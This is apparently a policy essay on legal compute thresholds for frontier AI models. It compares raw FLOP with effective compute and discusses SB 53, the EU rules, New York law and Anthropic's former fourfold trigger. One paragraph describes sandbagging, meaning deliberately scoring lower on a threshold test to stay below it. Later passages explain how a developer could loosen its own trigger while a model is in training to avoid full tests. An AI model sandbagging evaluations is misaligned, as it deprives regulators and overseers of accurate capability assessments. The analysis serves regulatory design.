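Developers need to know in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, because some legal duties begin before there is a model to test. SB 53 applies to a developer that has started training and intends to use enough computing power to exceed its threshold. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed the threshold there. Erben and colleagues thought companies could usually give a first notice three to four weeks before training, once they had allocated the computing power.

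A company could forecast effective compute from small trial models, but it would only know the actual figure after testing the trained model. If its methods worked better than expected, the company might discover near the end of training that it had been subject to the law from the start. This was a minor problem for Anthropic's trigger, because the tests it triggered needed a trained or partly trained model anyway.

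Raw FLOP is also easier for outsiders to check. An inspector can estimate the count from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, then compare it with an estimate from the model's size and the amount of training text. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. Newer chips are faster, but a cloud provider would probably still notice a job of this size without seeing the company's training methods.

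Checking a model's effective compute requires its test results, the baseline and the fitted curve. The developers published too little about their triggers to allow this check.

A legal threshold would also change companies' incentives. A company that wants to stay below the threshold could deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Since small differences in score become large differences in effective compute, a slightly lower score would be enough. Heim and Koessler think a technical measure such as loss would be harder to manipulate than a benchmark. A company can also stay below the threshold by reducing its raw FLOP, but this normally produces a weaker model unless the company uses distillation.

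Effective compute can better account for gains made after pretraining, although the private triggers made little use of this advantage. In the 2023 experiment on word problems, the trained judge required about 0.05% of the original training compute and improved performance as much as increasing that compute more than 26-fold. Under California's rules, adding the same proportion would raise a count of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 9.005 × 10²⁵, because the rules count only the extra computation. Measuring effective compute on the finished system could capture the improvement in performance.

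In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the FLOP count because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, the scaling laws described pretraining, and outside companies might fine-tune the same model many times. A year later, Heim co-wrote the Commission study, which recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters. The later position seems right, because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning.

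The private triggers do badly on most of these requirements, partly because companies wrote them only to schedule their own tests. Legislators could set a common baseline and require companies to publish their results, which would give effective compute a definite meaning and remove much of the difficulty of comparing it across companies. They could not make it measurable before training, and they would probably have to choose between a test that is easy to check and one that is a useful indicator of danger.

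### The debate over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler's main argument for raw FLOP is that a law needs a first filter that takes little effort to apply. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they argue that a company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and investigate the model's risks, and that the results should determine which safeguards it needs. If a low-risk model crosses the threshold, the main consequence for the company is then some extra testing and paperwork.

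They also list effective compute among the better proxies for risk, but argue that its quality depends entirely on the performance test behind it. If the test is loss, effective compute is about as informative as raw compute but appears to measure more. If the test is a set of dangerous tasks, it is more relevant to risk but has all the difficulties of capability testing. This is a strong objection to using effective compute as a first filter, though it is slightly unfair to the loss-based version, which, unlike raw compute, can detect a company whose methods are much better than its competitors'.

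Heim and Koessler's paper was partly a response to Hooker, who had questioned in 2024 whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They thought she had identified some real problems but had not paid enough attention to what a threshold is for. A threshold that only starts an investigation can be wrong fairly often and still be useful.

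The warning about obsolescence is harder to dismiss, but its urgency depends on how quickly methods improve. Under three of the estimates discussed earlier, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about five years (if efficiency grows 1.57-fold a year), two years and three months (2.8-fold) or 15 months (sixfold). A yearly review would be frequent enough at the slowest rate but might not be at the fastest, especially if the reviewer can only recommend changes to a legislature.

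It is unclear whether regulators should lower the threshold as methods improve. Heim and Koessler note that better methods let more companies train capable models, so a lower threshold could cover many start-ups and academic groups. They cite work by Pistillo and colleagues on the burden this would place on those developers and on the cost of overseeing so many of them. Society may also learn to defend itself against model abilities that were once dangerous. The threshold might then need to fall more slowly than efficiency improves, stay where it is or even rise.

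The Commission study recommended raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, and reviewing it twice a year. Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than cover every model above a fixed level of ability. The study also describes how efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and capability. These gains matter less for picking out the top models if all leading developers have similarly good methods, because ranking their models by raw FLOP then gives much the same order as ranking them by effective FLOP. Effective compute is most useful for a law that targets a fixed level of danger.

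Current laws focus mainly on frontier models. The EU refers to the most advanced models, and California's definition is meant for models "at the frontier". This makes the case for effective compute weaker than it would be under a law meant to stop, for example, any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

But raw FLOP can get even the ranking wrong, as it probably would for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Many of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 followed the hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations, it used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, so some of these models were probably well below 10²⁶. If so, raising the EU's threshold tenfold, as Erben and colleagues recommended, could have removed several leading models from the presumption. The Commission could still have designated them individually, but only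 if it had identified them without the threshold.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objected more broadly, criticising the EU's thresholds as "unidimensional" and as a shift away from the technologically neutral approach of the original proposal. Effective compute would only partly answer this criticism, because it is still one number and does not reflect who uses a model or for what purpose.

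Anthropic's recommendations for regulation do not include effective compute either. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic suggests that third parties should decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. This approach would rely more on expert judgement than a FLOP threshold or the company's old fourfold rule.

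### Ways to account for efficiency

A regulator could run a standard test by training a set of reference models, publishing the curve of their scores against training compute, and requiring each company to run its finished model on the same questions. Every company would then have the same baseline, which is the most obvious thing the private triggers lack. The regulator would have to keep some questions secret so that companies couldn't train on them, supervise the test to prevent sandbagging, and replace the questions once models began to answer nearly all of them correctly.

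The reference models would also be expensive. Erben and colleagues say that gathering evidence on efficiency through experiments is prohibitively costly, and ask whether the authorities could pay for studies that remove one improvement at a time. A well-funded agency might be able to run such studies at a small scale, though small experiments can miss gains that appear only in large models. A regulator able to run the whole system would probably learn more by spending the money on tests for dangerous abilities.

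A published conversion factor would take much less work. The regulator could announce each year how much training efficiency had improved, and companies would multiply their raw FLOP by the cumulative factor. If the official gain were 2.8-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ effective FLOP would correspond to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP after two years. The equivalent would be 4.1 × 10²⁵ at 1.57-fold a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ at sixfold. The law would therefore cover a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP at the two higher rates but not at the lowest.

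Because every company would use the same factor, this system amounts to a raw FLOP threshold that falls each year. It would be simple to apply, and companies would know the rule before training. But it would not distinguish companies with unusually good methods from those with poor ones, which was the main reason for using effective compute. Legislators who like this approach could write a falling schedule of raw FLOP thresholds into the law without mentioning effective compute. They would still have to decide whether the threshold should fall as fast as efficiency improves, given the burden on smaller companies.

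The threshold could instead rise automatically with the training compute of the largest models. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model, and Erben and colleagues suggest something similar. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶. If the largest run then grew fourfold in a year, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁶, even though a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would by then be more capable than one trained with the same compute a year earlier. This approach works for a law meant to cover only frontier models, but works badly for one meant to address a fixed danger.

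The remaining option is to keep raw FLOP as the first filter and test capabilities afterwards. This is probably the best of the four, because the inexpensive FLOP count only has to identify candidates, and the expensive tests determine what happens to them. Its weakness is that a dangerous model might never reach the FLOP threshold. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting the threshold fairly low, attaching mild duties to it and giving the regulator power to designate other models. The EU already has a version of that power.

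Effective compute could also help this system find models that the FLOP threshold misses. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Suppose a company reports 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its model performs like a reference model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶. The eightfold difference could mean that the company used excellent methods, trained on another model's output, or failed to report some of its compute. A regulator would want to know about any of these. It would not matter much if the true difference were sixfold or tenfold, because the regulator would use the figure only as a reason to ask questions. This use is closer to Anthropic's original use of effective compute than a legal threshold would be.

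### When the law enforces a company's own trigger

SB 53 lets a private trigger gain legal force without the legislature defining effective compute. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and security. If the company breaks its own framework, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

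The statute doesn't require a testing interval or a ratio. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. But one of the ten subjects the disclosures must cover is how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. A company could answer that it will publish one after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and it would then have a legal duty based on a measure the statute doesn't mention.

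The Attorney General's ability to enforce that duty would depend on the framework's wording. If the framework applies whenever effective compute "has risen" fourfold, the state could try to show that the company's calculation was wrong. If it applies when the company "determines" that effective compute has risen fourfold, the state might have to show that staff determined this and ignored it. A company that sincerely calculated a 3.8-fold rise would be in a much stronger position under the second wording.

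The records should at least exist, because a company that redacts trade secrets from its published documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years. California also protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. New York's first version had its own employee protections and required a yearly independent audit, but the amendments removed both, according to Cooley. The audit would have been a natural time to check how a company calculated its ratio.

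The larger problem is that the company can change the rule. Under SB 53 it only has to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and New York has the same 30-day rule. Suppose a company's framework requires full tests after a fourfold rise, and staff expect a model now in training to reach fivefold next month. The company could raise the threshold to sixfold today, publish its reasons four weeks later, and never have to run the full tests on that model.

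The company could not legally lie about its reasons, because both laws prohibit materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A reason such as "our measurements have become more reliable, so we need fewer full tests" would be hard to challenge unless internal messages showed that nobody believed it. Neither law requires the new rule to be as strict as the old one.

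Anthropic's procedure for changing its voluntary policy is stricter in some ways. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new version by the date it takes effect. This prevents a team under deadline pressure from quietly changing a number. But everyone who approves the change is inside the company, and Anthropic removed the fourfold rule under this kind of procedure.

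Enforcement can also discourage companies from writing precise triggers. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late and reported this itself. If the three-month deadline had been part of an enforceable framework, the delay could have been a violation. A company that had promised only to test "significantly more capable" models would have faced little legal risk. The penalty is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for one that just meets the $500 million limit, but the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit over safety could be far greater. A company's lawyers would probably recommend the vaguer wording.

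Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic deals with SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance frameworks, although it says its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some legal requirements. OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule less than two months after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but it gave other reasons for doing so, and there is no evidence that the law played a part. Even if Anthropic had kept the rule, the rule might not have been enforceable unless it also appeared in the compliance framework.

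In Europe, companies can also use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025. For any trigger that a company sets for itself, whether under a code or in a Californian framework, a regulator needs to know who chose the number, how the company measures it and whether the company can change it while a model is in training.

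California and New York have adopted a rule closer to the calendar half of the private triggers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. California lets the company specify the other schedule, whereas New York's regulator has to agree to it. Either state can easily tell when a summary is late, without knowing how quickly the company's methods are improving. But the rule covers "any assessment" the company has made, so it doesn't by itself require a new one.

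A law could make private triggers harder to weaken without dictating the measure. It could require each company to set its baseline, test and multiple before training a model and keep them for that model. A stricter trigger could take effect at once, but a looser one would apply only to models whose training began after the company published the change. In the earlier example, the company could still move from fourfold to sixfold, but the model already in training would have to undergo the tests.

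This would not make the ratios comparable between companies, and a company could still choose a weak trigger from the start. To prevent weak triggers, a state would need to set a minimum standard or have the power to reject a framework. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to require companies to disclose their ratios and methods. California's law grants no similar authority, so requiring disclosure there would probably take another bill.
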